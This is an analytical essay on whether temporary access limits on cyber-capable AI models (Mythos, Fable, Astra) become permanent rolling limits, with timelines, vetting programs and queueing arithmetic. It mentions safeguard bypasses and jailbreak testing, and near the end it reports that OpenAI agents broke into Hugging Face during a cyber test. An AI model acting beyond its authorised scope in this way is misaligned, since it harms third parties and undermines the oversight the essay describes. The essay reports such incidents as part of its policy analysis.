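# The treadmill problem: new AI generations, recurring attacker advantage, and temporary limits that may not end

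## What is the worry about temporary limits on AI?

Developers and governments sometimes restrict who can use a powerful AI model, so that the people and institutions it could harm have time to prepare. Supporters usually call these limits temporary. The treadmill problem is the worry that some limit will always be in force, because a new generation of models may favor attackers again before defenders have adapted to the last one. The name is informal, and most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity.

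On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at breaking software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their code before attackers had anything similar. This approach, in which selected defenders get a model before the public does, is defender-first release. Six weeks later, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned open-source software itself and reported about 530 serious flaws to its maintainers, who had fixed 75.

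On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic launched a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which it rated as comparable to the first model or somewhat stronger. It expected more capable models within months. The repairs were still far from finished on November 2, by which time Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. The true share fixed is probably somewhat higher, since some reports may be false alarms and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

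### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash that machine.

An exploit is a working method for turning a flaw into an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, warns against treating finding flaws and building exploits as the same skill. A single flaw is often of little use to an attacker. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the computer.

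A patch is a software update that removes a flaw, and it protects only the users who install it. After a flaw is discovered, people still have to confirm and report it, write and test a fix, and install the update. Rushing this work can be risky. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. According to Just Security, users have for years taken weeks to months to install patches after their release. So far, AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the installation of patches, and some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

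The same AI model can help both attackers and defenders because both start by asking it to find the flaws in a program. The defender then asks for a patch and the attacker for an exploit, though defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw is real or to test their own networks. Engineers call such a capability dual use. The main difference between the two sides is timing, since an attacker benefits as soon as an exploit works, while a defender is safe only once the patch is installed. The offense window is the period in which a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

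### The argument

Three more terms make it possible to state the worry exactly. A capability generation is a new model, or a group of models released at about the same time, that can do things its predecessors could not. Defense maturity time, D, runs from the first appearance of a capability until defenses against its misuse are widely in place. The generation interval, G, is the time between one capability generation and the next. The argument then goes:

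1. Each capability generation opens an offense window.
2. The window stays open until defenses mature, which takes a time D.
3. The next capability generation arrives after a time G that is shorter than D.
4. Developers or governments keep a limit in force as long as any offense window is open.
5. Therefore some limit is always in force.

The conclusion still allows every individual limit to end. Mythos Preview could become freely available next year and its successor the year after, and whoever promised that each limit was temporary would have kept the promise both times. But each time, a newer model would already be under a limit, so the result would be a rolling limit that always covers the newest model.

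In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, uses the same image to describe three decades in which attackers innovated and defenders caught up. He says this pattern held only because defenders could still close the gap. He expects Project Glasswing to provide more time but not to change that contest. The argument above adds that restrictions on access will have to last as long as the contest does.

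Each premise could turn out to be false, and different evidence would show it.

**Each generation opens an offense window.** This is false if a new model gives attackers no new abilities. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts the claim for Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that the model finds flaws better than its rivals do and complains that Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to check. The outside results that Anthropic cites suggest otherwise but don't settle the question. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, but that compares two Anthropic models. The security company XBOW compared Mythos Preview with all existing models and reported a significant step up, but its test measured exploits against web software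 rather than flaw-finding. Even if Schneier is right about finding flaws, better exploits alone could open a window.

The premise could also hold for a while and then fail. If future models search code that earlier models have already cleaned and find little worth attacking, new generations will stop giving attackers a temporary advantage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company expects to face challenges of this kind again but hopes the work will end in a permanent advantage for defenders. Both can be true only if that advantage comes after some further rounds.

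**Defenses take a time D to mature.** Defense clearly takes some time, so what matters is whether D can shrink. The measurement to watch is how long it takes for most users to install a fix, since a patch protects no one until it is installed. There are signs that organizations can move quickly when they repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for companies, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source software takes longer to fix because the work usually depends on volunteers. Steffenson's preferred remedy is for engineers to redesign power grids and water plants so that even a successful intruder could not cause the worst failures. That defense would not need to be rebuilt for every new model.

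**The next generation of AI arrives before defenders have secured their systems against the last one.** When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that securing the world's infrastructure "might take years" and that AI would advance substantially within months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, counts two notable jumps two months apart, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and then Mythos. It also cites a UK government estimate that AI cyber capabilities double every four months.

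A slowdown in AI progress would refute the premise, and so would a run of models that improve at everything except attack. Mythos 5 may not count as a new generation. If it is only somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview and can do nothing new, it is an upgrade within one capability generation, and nine weeks is too short a value for G. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that Mythos's coding score and the leading models' ability to find flaws were roughly in line with earlier trends. That makes Mythos less surprising than a model that broke from those trends, but it also makes real successors more likely.

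**Limits stay while any window is open.** This is a claim about what people will decide, and one contrary decision would disprove it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. The public model, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying system as Mythos 5, and it came out while most of the reported flaws were still unpatched. But it came with safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. Because one kind of limit had replaced another, the release is weak evidence against the premise. Stronger evidence would be a developer dropping such safeguards from its newest model while defenders were still exposed.

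Limits can also stop working without anyone lifting them. OODA Loop, a security news site, argues that access controls can only be temporary, since other developers soon match each new model. Once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, defenders may be no safer than before the limit.

### Why the word "temporary" matters

Limits on access leave a few companies and officials to decide who may use a general-purpose technology. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects to this on democratic grounds. Its main example comes from three days after the release of Fable 5. Amazon warned the White House of a way around the model's safeguards, and the government barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals, so it withdrew both products from everyone. Other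 countries learned that Washington could cut off their access at will. The government had also recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, which raised the suspicion that officials could use safety rules to punish a company that had fallen out of favor.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who want managed access to continue, acknowledge that it delays benefits, makes developers' claims harder to verify and divides the world into AI haves and have-nots.

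Defenders of limits on AI usually say the limits are temporary. That is a good defense if true, because people accept many emergency measures that they would reject as permanent ones. Even the Stimson Center, which denies that restriction can be a lasting solution, allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. But if the premises of the treadmill problem hold, someone who agrees to one temporary limit has in practice agreed to an endless series of them.

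The argument does not apply to people who openly want permanent limits, since they never promised that the limits would be temporary. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, have proposed tracking advanced chips, securing model parameters and building in safeguards to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely.

### Adaptation buffers

The idea that society can gain time and then use it comes from work on adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm. One changes which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. The other, adaptation, holds both of those fixed and reduces the damage that follows. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can hide its employees' contact details so that the attempt is harder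 to make, train staff so that it fails, or plant false documents so that a successful thief gains little.

Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions on a fixed level of capability to weaken with time because reaching that level keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. They recommend a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They advise developers to release models in stages to give that cycle time to run, and they warn that AI may create problems faster than society can implement solutions.

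In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the period between knowing what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and their being able to do it the "adaptation buffer." She favors better forecasting, which makes the buffer start earlier, and modest delays in release, which make it end later. She opposes trying to stop the spread of a dangerous capability permanently. A system that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years, so a ban would have to cover more and more people, becoming more invasive and less effective. She adds that many advocates of such bans, when pressed, turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

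Toner defines a buffer for one capability, and Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation the same way. Delaying a capability, preparing for it, and then letting it spread is a coherent plan when there is only one. Neither definition covers what happens when a second buffer begins while defenders are still working through the first, with the same overloaded maintainers and hospital IT departments responsible for both. Toner recognizes this danger and is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive at once, amid other upheavals and within a few years.

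A succession of buffers also changes what the limit covers. Toner's case against permanent restriction concerns fixed capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She expressly exempts policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time. A rolling limit is such a policy, because it stops restricting each capability as it becomes cheap and moves on to the newest model, which only a few companies can afford to build. So while falling costs would defeat a permanent ban on any one capability, they do much less to end a rolling limit.

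## Have temporary limits been lifted so far?

Developers have lifted some temporary limits, and one early limit ended completely. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and watched for misuse. On November 5, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model, which anyone could then download and run unsupervised. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy.

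No limit from 2026 has ended as cleanly.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available, but hoped eventually to offer all its users models of the same class. It said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs, which it would try out first on a weaker model from its Opus line.

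That condition concerns Anthropic's own software, so Anthropic could meet it while hospitals and power grids were still running unpatched programs.

Meanwhile, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, for which it had set aside up to $100 million to cover members' usage. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Each new member had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing was reaching well under 1 percent of them.

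On June 2, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. On June 9, 63 days after the original restriction, it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5 to the public. As evidence, it said outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. But Anthropic had not said in advance what result would be good enough, so outsiders could not have predicted when the limit would end or checked that its condition had been met.

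The public got the model with some of its abilities restricted. When a classifier detects a restricted subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The cybersecurity restrictions covered exploits and other steps of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving between machines inside a network. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, because Anthropic chose to release it early with overly broad blocking rather than wait until the blocking was precise. Anthropic also restricted distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's answers.

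Anthropic also restricted requests about building frontier language models, and at first users could not see when this safeguard was applied. The software developer Simon Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The company kept the restriction but made it visible, admitted that hiding it had been the wrong choice, and sent these requests to Opus 4.8 as well.

Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, went only to Glasswing members, with a program for selected biologists to follow.

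On June 9, Anthropic added another rule, under which it would keep all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. The rule covers Fable 5, Mythos 5 and all future models of similar or greater capability. Anthropic named no date or condition for ending it.

### The export controls of June 12

On June 12, after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed its own limit, a ban on foreign users that took both models offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

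The ban lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

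The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments Anthropic lists mostly concern future models. If a model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic will also quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks, give them its reports on attackers before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

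Part of the list restates cooperation that was already under way, and nothing on it gives officials an explicit right to stop a release. But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A company that had to withdraw its main product overnight has good reason to wait for approval next time, whether or not the law requires it. The export controls have been lifted, but they led to a testing procedure that starts again with each model that advances the frontier.

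### Did the blocked categories narrow?

Anthropic has narrowed the biology and cybersecurity categories since June. On August 7, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85 percent. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still of no use for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 percent figure measures the drop in blocked requests, not in blocked subjects.

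The larger change came with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic (2026) released on September 1 as one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, any user may now use the public version to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 percent less often. The safeguards still redirect penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) and scans of compiled programs when the user doesn't have the source code.

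Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly because of its ability to find flaws, one of two abilities that prompted the restriction. Twenty-one weeks later, it let the public use that ability in a model descended from the one it had rated as at least comparable to Mythos Preview. This is the best example so far of a limit on a dangerous capability ending. Defenders had not caught up by then, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known fix two months later. The company justified the change by saying that finding flaws is the kind of work that makes software safer.

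Other restrictions grew. The September release made distillation harder by preventing new developer accounts from keeping the record of the model's reasoning if they edit earlier parts of a conversation. For future models, Anthropic will extend that rule to all users.

The cyber restrictions have also spread to cheaper models. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in February, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. By November, both Opus 5.5 and the less expensive Sonnet 5.5 had such safeguards, and Anthropic asked security professionals to apply if they wanted them relaxed.

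Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a public version with strong safeguards and a version for vetted users. Biology requests that the public version hands over now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most of the company's products, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For those requests, unverified users get a model no better than the one they got in June, although Anthropic has released several stronger ones since.

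### Who can get the restricted version?

Anthropic has loosened its rules on who may use Mythos much more than its rules on what the public may ask. In April, access meant membership in a group of about 50 organizations that the company had chosen. On October 6 it opened three levels of access to applicants, and it added Mythos 5.2 to all of them in November. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

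- **Defense Access** covers work such as analyzing malicious software, responding to break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organizations. They need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorized penetration testing. Only organizations qualify, with up to 75 users each, and they must attest to background checks and other security controls. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
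- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Each organization can have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target date. Existing Glasswing members move to this level without a new review for current models.

An independent researcher with a passport can therefore apply to use the newest Mythos model for defensive work, which was impossible in April. Approval also extends to future models, so vetted defenders should not have to reapply for each new generation. This matters for the treadmill problem because getting each new model to defenders sooner is one way to shorten an offense window.

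The checks remain, and some have become stricter. From December 15, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login methods. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also weighs an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced cyber capabilities, and opening the program to more applicants does not change that.

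### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI has adopted a similar system, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. In mid-2026, it offered verified defenders GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, and offered a smaller group a specialized version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. A contract did not guarantee access, and approved customers could not pass that access on to their own clients.

On August 10, OpenAI replaced this with two levels, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with safeguards adjusted for their work. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for cybersecurity. Individuals and organizations can apply for both. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use, restricts them to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, individual users have also needed a hardware security key.

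The difference between Blue and Red access is large. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Blue access. The specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red access, completed 95.0 percent, up from 57.3 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. So the limits on this kind of work loosened considerably between the two specialized models, but only for people who had passed the strictest checks.

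OpenAI has also delayed a model and then released it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7 the company said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, until it had the safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for what precautions a model needs, given its dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws and build exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Despite this rating, OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the delay.

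As with Fable 5, the release left other limits in place. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to expand it through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the expansion depended on OpenAI being confident that the model had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Again, only the company can judge whether this condition has been met.

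The newest limit began on November 5, when OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialized version of Astra. Only a selected group of customers approved for Daybreak Red can use it so far, and OpenAI has said it will extend access to the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

| Limit | Start | Stated condition for ending it | What ended | What stayed |
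|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 held back | Feb 14, 2019 | No fixed condition; OpenAI watched for misuse | OpenAI published the full model on Nov 5, 2019 | Nothing |
| Mythos Preview withheld from the public | Apr 7, 2026 | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Public access to a model of the same class on June 9 | Blocked subjects for the public; vetting for Mythos |
| Fable's biology blocks | June 9, 2026 | More precise classifiers | Most blocks on health and school questions, Aug 7 | Blocks on professional research |
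| Fable's cyber blocks | June 9, 2026 | More precise classifiers | The block on finding flaws in source code, Sept 1 | Blocks on exploits and penetration testing |
| 30-day data retention | June 9, 2026 | None | Eligible customers gained an exemption, Sept 1 | The default rule, which also covers future models |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | Settled in talks with Anthropic | All controls, June 30 | Early government testing of future frontier models |
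| Astra delayed | Aug 7, 2026 | Safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires | The delay, Sept 3 | Vetting for advanced cyber work; monitoring |
| GPT-6 Cyber restricted to selected customers | Nov 5, 2026 | None; OpenAI plans to include all Daybreak Red customers | Nothing so far | Vetting and monitoring |

### Models, requests, users and monitoring

A "temporary limit" can mean a limit on a model, on a type of request, or on who may make requests, or it can mean monitoring the people who make them. These four have ended at very different speeds.

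Limits on whole models have been short. Anthropic's lasted 63 days, OpenAI's 27 and the government's 18. Someone who mainly cares whether the public can use the newest general model would say both companies kept their word.

Limits on types of request have narrowed but not disappeared. Unverified users can now find the kinds of flaws in source code that only Glasswing members could find in April, but they still cannot turn those flaws into exploits, which members could already do then.

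The limits on who may request access have also loosened. Access was first offered to a list of invited organizations, and now an individual can apply. But neither company has dropped the checks for its most capable cyber model or named a condition for doing so.

Monitoring has mostly grown. Anthropic softened its retention rule after customers complained. Under a new system, large customers will be able to keep the stored data on infrastructure they control, and until it is ready, eligible ones can use Fable without any retention. Automated monitoring will still run on the data customers hold. OpenAI went further with Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, looking for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Over the summer, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into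 another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. Better-patched software would reduce the damage from a model that takes such actions but would not make the model trustworthy, so this monitoring could outlast any offense window.

Some limit has applied to Anthropic's strongest model every day since April 7. The treadmill argument predicts this, but so does the more hopeful view that the limits will end when defenses mature, because defenses have not matured yet. Eight months is too short to tell which is right.

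Anthropic wrote its retention rule, its verification program and its commitments to the government to cover models it had not yet built, so the limits already extend to each new model. They have not clearly lifted from older models, as rolling limits should. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, and it still reserves Mythos 5.1 for vetted users although a newer version exists. When cheaper models became good enough at hacking to cause concern, Anthropic extended the cyber blocks to them.

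So far this looks like a rolling limit for flaw-finding and an expanding one for exploits. If either company lets unverified users build exploits as capably as Mythos Preview could in April 2026, while keeping stronger models restricted, the limit will be rolling for exploits too.

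## When do successive offense windows run together?

Offense windows run together when a new one opens before the last has closed. How often that happens depends on how long each window lasts and how often new ones open. Nobody has measured either well, so the arithmetic is an illustration rather than a forecast.

### How long is a limit useful?

A limit on access can stop being useful in two ways. Defenses may mature, which takes the time D. Or attackers may get the capability by another route, for instance by stealing the model or downloading a rival one. The diffusion lag, L, is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading lab and its availability to attackers by other routes. The useful length of the limit, R, is the shorter of the two:

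R = min(D, L)

Suppose defenses take 18 months to mature but attackers get the capability after 6. Then R is 6 months. The offense window stays open for another year, but the limit no longer keeps the capability from attackers.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a similar rule in a mathematical model of defender-first release. A head start succeeds only if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the AI model becomes public. In one example, where defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and an endless one would do hardly any better. If defenders instead need about five months and adversaries about a year, the same formula gives a one-year head start a 70 percent chance of success.

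Extra routes to a capability shorten L. In Commey's model, if attackers have two independent routes that would each take a year on average, they get the capability in six months on average, because they need only one route to work. Similarly, if D and L each average a year and vary randomly in the same way, R averages only six months.

L also differs between attackers. A spy agency may be able to steal a model or build its own, while an amateur has to wait until one is freely available. So a limit may still stop the amateur after it has become useless against the agency.

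### How much of the time would some limit be in force?

Suppose every capability generation opens an offense window, and developers restrict each new model for a fixed time R. If a new generation arrives every G, some limit is in force for a fraction R/G of the time when R is shorter than G, and all of the time once R reaches G.

If generations instead arrive at random, with an average interval of G, limits sometimes overlap and sometimes leave a gap. A given moment is free of limits only if no generation arrived during the preceding period of length R. The chance of that is e^(-R/G), where e is about 2.718, which is also the share of time free of limits. The average unbroken run of limits lasts G(e^(R/G) - 1).

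The formula for the run comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In an M/G/∞ queue, customers arrive at random and never wait, because there is always a free server. (This G stands for "general", not the generation interval.) If each generation is a customer and each limit is the time spent serving one, an unbroken run of limits is a "busy period". Ferreira (2021), in *Laplace Transform Effectiveness in the M|G|∞ Queue Busy Period Probabilistic Study*, gives its average length as (e^ρ - 1)/λ. The arrival rate λ is 1/G, and ρ, the arrival rate times the average service time, is R/G. The formula depends on the average service time but not on the spread, so the limits can differ in length.

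With G at six months, the formulas give:

| R | Time free of limits, even arrivals | Time free of limits, random arrivals | Average run of limits, random arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 61% | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0% | 37% | 10 months |
| 12 months | 0% | 14% | 38 months |
| 24 months | 0% | 2% | 27 years |

Random arrivals leave more free time because some limits overlap. But the runs lengthen very quickly as R grows. The average run goes from about three years to about 27 when limits last two years instead of one, although the two lengths sound similar when a developer announces them.

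The spacing of actual releases falls between even and random. Epoch AI lists 13 models that each set a new record on its index of general AI capability between September 2024 and June 2026. They arrived 53 days apart on average, and the gaps varied about half as much as they would have if the models had arrived at random.

### What would change the result?

**Faster defense does not help if generations speed up equally.** The share of free time depends only on the ratio of R to G, so halving both leaves it at 14 percent. The average run falls from 38 months to 19, but the average gap between runs also falls, from six months to three.

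The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, and has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If a generation means a gain of 7 points, G fell from 14 months to 6. With R fixed at 12 months, that would cut free time from 42 percent to 14 percent. Defenders would have to reduce R to about 5 months to get back to 42 percent. The index measures general ability rather than skill at hacking, so the real change in G could be larger or smaller.

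If L is shorter than D, speeding up defense doesn't change R until D drops below L. R can also shrink for a bad reason, when attackers get the capability sooner. If defenses take 24 months but attackers need only 3, 61 percent of the time is free of useful limits, but only 2 percent is free of offense windows.

L and G may also shrink together. Cheaper training spreads existing capabilities to smaller developers, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that the largest investor can use the same savings to reach a higher level of performance. Progress can therefore make one limit useless and also create the reason for the next one.

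**Free time increases substantially when fewer generations open an offense window.** If only a share p of generations opens one, the effective interval between windows rises from G to G/p. Suppose R is 12 months and a new generation arrives every 6 months. If half of the generations open a window, the effective interval is 12 months and 37 percent of the time is free. If a quarter do, the interval is 24 months and 61 percent is free, the same share as if every generation opened a window but R were cut to three months.

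The value of p depends on what counts as a generation. For Epoch AI's record-setting models, an effective interval of six months would mean that about three in ten opened a window. Anthropic has replaced its most capable restricted model every 72 days on average since April. If each replacement opened a new window and R were 12 months, less than 1 percent of the time would be free of open windows. That is the worst case, since some of these models may be upgrades that don't open a new window.

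**A developer can lift every limit on time and still always have some limit in force.** With evenly spaced generations, this happens whenever R is at least as long as G. If each limit lasts a year and a new model arrives every six months, two models are always under a limit after the first six months.

### Do defenses built for one generation work against the next?

The formulas assume that closing each window is a separate job that takes at least as long as the last. That is too pessimistic if defenses carry over. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends heavy investment in resilience, which distributes defenses across society, over attempts to stop AI from spreading, which rely on a single chokepoint. Resilience defenses need not be tied to one model.

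Toner suggests building defensive products that improve as AI does, so that defenders could benefit from a new model without starting again. She also thinks the newest models can, to some extent and in some cases, defend against attacks by older ones.

If defensive work carries over from one generation to the next, the treadmill could end even if new generations kept coming. Suppose defenses against the first generation take 12 months, and each later generation needs half as much work as the one before. With a new generation every six months, the first day without a limit comes after 15 months. The gaps between limits then grow, because each limit is shorter than the last.

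However, the formulas may also be too optimistic. An M/G/∞ queue has unlimited servers, so the formulas assume that defenders can work on any number of generations at once without slowing down. In practice, many of the same people have to work on every generation. If one team needs 12 months per generation and must finish each before starting the next, a new generation every six months creates a backlog that never clears. D is 12 months for the first generation, 18 for the second and 24 for the third. Eventually attackers get each new capability before the team has started on it.

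The slow repair of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported looks more like the backlog, but those flaws had built up over decades. A large initial backlog could still be followed by less work later, as long as new models don't keep finding as many flaws in code that maintainers have already repaired.

### Do limits end when they stop being useful?

Developers can lift a limit before R has passed or keep it long afterward. Anthropic lifted its block on flaw-finding before defenses had matured, but it never released Mythos Preview.

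A limit on one model can lose much of its value quickly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, published 23 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A second developer's model scored 71.4 percent on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos, and completed the same 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The paper accepts that restricting a model gains time against specific exploits, but argues that it gains less against the whole class of capability. The test shows that the useful length of Anthropic's limit depended partly on what another company did. It doesn't show that L was 23 days, because attackers don't necessarily have a capability when a second company does.

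Commey points out that developers have commercial reasons to keep a limit in place. Controlled access protects subscription revenue and gives the developer data about how customers use the model, whether or not it still improves security. Developers also have commercial reasons to release too early, such as winning users while other people bear the harm from misuse. The actual length of a limit could therefore be longer or shorter than R, and the formulas for how often people would live under some limit should use the actual length. A single limit that never ends would bring the free share to zero.

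If developers did lift each limit once open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) caught up, there would be substantial gaps between limits. Commey cites the UK institute's estimate that these models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If arrivals are random and G is six months, no limit would be in force 51 percent of the time with a four-month lag, or 31 percent with a seven-month lag.

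### Does a rolling limit count as permanent?

A rolling limit eventually lets the public use each model and then applies to the next, unlike a permanent limit, which keeps one model from the public forever. If R is 12 months, the public is always a year behind the most advanced models, although the models it can use keep improving.

The best argument for calling a rolling limit temporary is that it only delays access to each capability. A small company that wants to check its own code for flaws needs a model that is good enough, and once it has one, it can keep using it while newer models are limited. Similarly, some new drugs are always in trials, but patients eventually get the ones that pass, and few people would call this a permanent ban on new medicine.

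The best argument for calling a rolling limit permanent is that many people need AI to compete with someone else. A security company without the newest model may lose customers to one that has it, and getting today's model next year won't close the gap. Drug trials differ because they don't usually give one group of companies a new drug to use against its competitors. A rolling limit also requires someone to keep deciding who can be trusted with the newest model. The Stimson Center's objection to concentrated power applies to that role, even if the model changes every few months.

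*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the emphasis on relative ability. In its simulation of a contest between attackers and defenders, the defenders' results depend much more on how far ahead of the attackers they are than on how capable both sides are. The paper models only one release and leaves repeated releases to future work. But the best head start it calculates for Mythos Preview, about 168 days, would take up 92 percent of a six-month interval between generations.

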